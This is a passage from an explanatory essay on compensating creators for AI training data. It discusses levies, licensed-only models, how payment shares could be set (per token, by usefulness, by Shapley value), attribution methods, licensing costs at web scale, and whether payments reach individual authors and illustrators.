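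India's plan would give many creators money they would not otherwise receive, and new companies would owe nothing until they had sales. The plan does nothing for creators who object to training itself. Most of the Australian authors surveyed would turn down any sum. Under India's plan, a novelist who felt the same way would be paid and have her book used anyway, and she might reasonably prefer an opt-out.

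Levies move further away from individual permission. In 1965 West Germany began charging makers of tape recorders a fee because buyers would use them to copy music at home. Many European countries now add a charge to phones or storage devices. Collecting societies share the income using sales and broadcast figures, since nobody knows what people copied. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, has proposed a similar charge on generative AI that can replace human creative work, with the money going to collecting societies' social and cultural funds.

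Such a levy would depend on a product's ability to compete with human work, not on where the company trained the model or whether the training infringed copyright. The money would also reach people harmed by competition whose work was never used for training. But the levy would weaken the link between a creator's work and the payment. An illustrator could lose commissions to a generator trained on her drawings while the levy funded a grant for a young sculptor.

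### Models trained only on permitted work

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that Ed Newton-Rex founded in January 2024, certifies models whose developers had permission for their training data. The data must be licensed by the rights holders, in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, or owned by the developer, and the developer cannot rely on fair use for any of it. Most of the first models certified were music generators. The label helps customers who want to avoid unlicensed training, but its reliability depends on what developers disclose.

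A rights holder can license a work for training without the creator's consent. If an academic publisher licenses a monograph, the resulting model could count as licensed even if nobody consulted the author. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator mainly on Adobe Stock pictures, under terms that contributors had accepted before Firefly existed. It pays them a yearly bonus based on how many pictures they have on the site and how often customers license them. Some contributors objected that they had agreed to sell pictures, not to train a competitor. About 5 percent of Firefly's original training images were AI-generated, some with Midjourney, so work taken without permission may have influenced Firefly indirectly.

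Developers can also avoid using work without permission and pay nobody. In June 2025 EleutherAI, whose earlier corpus had included Books3, released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two models trained on it, each with seven billion weights, performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size. This is good evidence that developers can build a useful model from permitted text, though the Llama models were about two years old. It is discouraging for novelists who hope to sell licences, because developers can offer less for other text when they can do more with free text.

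### Why shares are hard to set

If a developer paid creators $100 million a year for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and divided the money by length, every million tokens would earn $10. A novel of 160,000 tokens would earn $1.60 a year, a 400-token poem less than half a cent, and a website with 50 million tokens of automatically written product descriptions $500.

This rule is easy to check but hard to defend, because it pays for quantity. Payments also depend heavily on who is allowed to share. If only published books qualified, and they made up 100 billion of the tokens, the novel would earn $160. Paying per picture has the same problem. If $100 million were spread evenly over the 2.32 billion English-captioned images in LAION-5B, the fox illustrator would receive about $22 for her 500 drawings, the same as a shop that had posted 500 photographs of tap fittings.

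A developer could instead pay creators according to how much their kind of work improves the model, measured by training it with and without that work. Norwegian researchers made this comparison in 2024 with national collections of text. Adding books and newspapers generally improved their language models, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse at the tasks tested, so those novelists would get nothing if payment depended strictly on usefulness. The tasks probably explain part of this, since learning from dialogue helps little on a test of factual questions, but any choice of tasks favours some creators over others.

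Similar works cause a further problem. Suppose a model earns $80 when trained on the work of either of two romance novelists, and $100 when trained on both. Removing one novelist would reduce its earnings by only $20. If each is paid for the loss her absence would cause, they get $20 each, and the developer keeps $60 that it could not have earned without at least one of them. With thousands of similar novelists, removing any one would barely reduce earnings, so each would be paid almost nothing.

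Economists' standard answer is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Each work's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the works could arrive. Novelist A adds $80 if she comes first and $20 if she comes second, so her share is $50. B's share is the same, so the shares now add up to the full $100. The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of works. Two works need results for four versions of the corpus, including the empty one, and 20 works need more than a million. For 482,460 books, nobody could train models on even a tiny fraction of the versions, so any real scheme would have to treat works in large groups or rely on rough estimates.

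### What attribution methods can do

Attribution methods are meant to link a particular output to the works behind it, so that creators can be paid when their work is used. They work best when a chatbot fetches articles while answering, because the system has a record of what it fetched and the company can share income among those sources. ProRata, an American start-up, shares half the revenue of its AI search service with publishers in this way, but it still has to judge how much each article contributed to an answer.

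Output that comes from the weights alone is much harder to trace. One family of methods, called influence functions, estimates how the output would have changed if a given work had been missing from training or had counted for a little more. Anthropic researchers applied them in 2023 to language models with up to 52 billion weights. Influence functions take a lot of computation to run on a whole corpus and only approximate the effect of retraining. They also require access to the model and its training data, so an illustrator cannot use them to check a developer's calculations.

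A method that needs less computation compares the output with works in the corpus and pays for the closest matches. It is useful for finding near-copies, but resemblance does not show that a work influenced the output. A generated fox might look most like the illustrator's drawing because both follow the same nineteenth-century tradition, or because an imitator's copies of her work were in the corpus. The method also encourages people to post large numbers of generic pictures in the hope of matching many outputs.

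These methods could be good enough for a royalty pool, where approximate payments are normal. Radio royalties, for example, have long relied on samples of what stations played. The methods are much less suitable for proving in court that a particular picture came from a particular drawing.

### Whether licensing can work at web scale

Developers often say that licensing is impossible at the scale they need. Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office in 2023 that paying rights holders more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A rough calculation partly supports this. The Anthropic settlement paid about 2 cents a token, assuming a typical book has 160,000 tokens. At that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would cost nearly $200 billion.

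Nobody is proposing to pay book prices for product descriptions. Licensing the four million books in Google's 2022 training data at HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 each would cost $20 billion, and no developer is likely to want them all at that price. A company that can pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit could afford a smaller selection.

Finding the owners was also easier than developers had suggested, at least for books. The settlement's administrator reached a potential owner for 99.5 percent of the listed titles, but the list contained only books with identification numbers and registrations, which are the easiest to trace. The administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 a title. Spending that much to find the owner of a picture that earns 4 cents makes no sense. Licensing therefore looks feasible for books, journals, newspapers and stock photographs, but pictures on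 an illustrator's portfolio page would need a collective scheme, a levy or an exception.

### Whether licensing favours large companies

Direct deals suit rich developers. A start-up cannot match what Amazon pays The New York Times, and if publishers began to sell exclusive rights, it might not be able to buy a licence at any price. Large sellers benefit too, because a developer would rather sign one contract with a publisher of 20,000 titles than 20,000 contracts with individual authors.

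The objection is weaker against collective and compulsory schemes. A society can offer every developer the same tariff and charge according to revenue, as India's committee proposed, so that a research group with no sales pays little or nothing. Start-ups are at a disadvantage even when training is free, because computing power and engineers cost far more than most of them can raise. Licensing would add to that disadvantage by an amount that depends on the price.

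### Whether the money reaches individuals

This seems to me the hardest objection for anyone who supports licensing as a way to keep creators in work. By the autumn of 2025, the settlement's administrators had found contact details for 97 percent of publishers but only 66 percent of authors, according to Wolters Kluwer. News and platform deals pay the newspapers and platforms, and even a perfectly fair split of $100 million would give an illustrator $22.

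Supporters point out that contracts can require a minimum share for creators, as French law does for journalists, and that collecting societies can pay authors their half directly, without it passing through a publisher. Rules can also exclude automatic text and tap fittings, so that more of the money goes to people who make a living from their work. A few hundred dollars a year from several developers would matter to many novelists, whose earnings are often low.

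Creators can also value a licence for its conditions. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told Veltman that a rights holder could permit training but restrict how the work appears in a chatbot's answers. An author might accept $2,500 mainly because the contract bars the model from reproducing the book's text, and an illustrator might license her drawings cheaply on condition that the generator won't respond to her name. Creators can bargain for such terms only if they can refuse, which is why many of them prefer a small voluntary market to a larger compulsory one.
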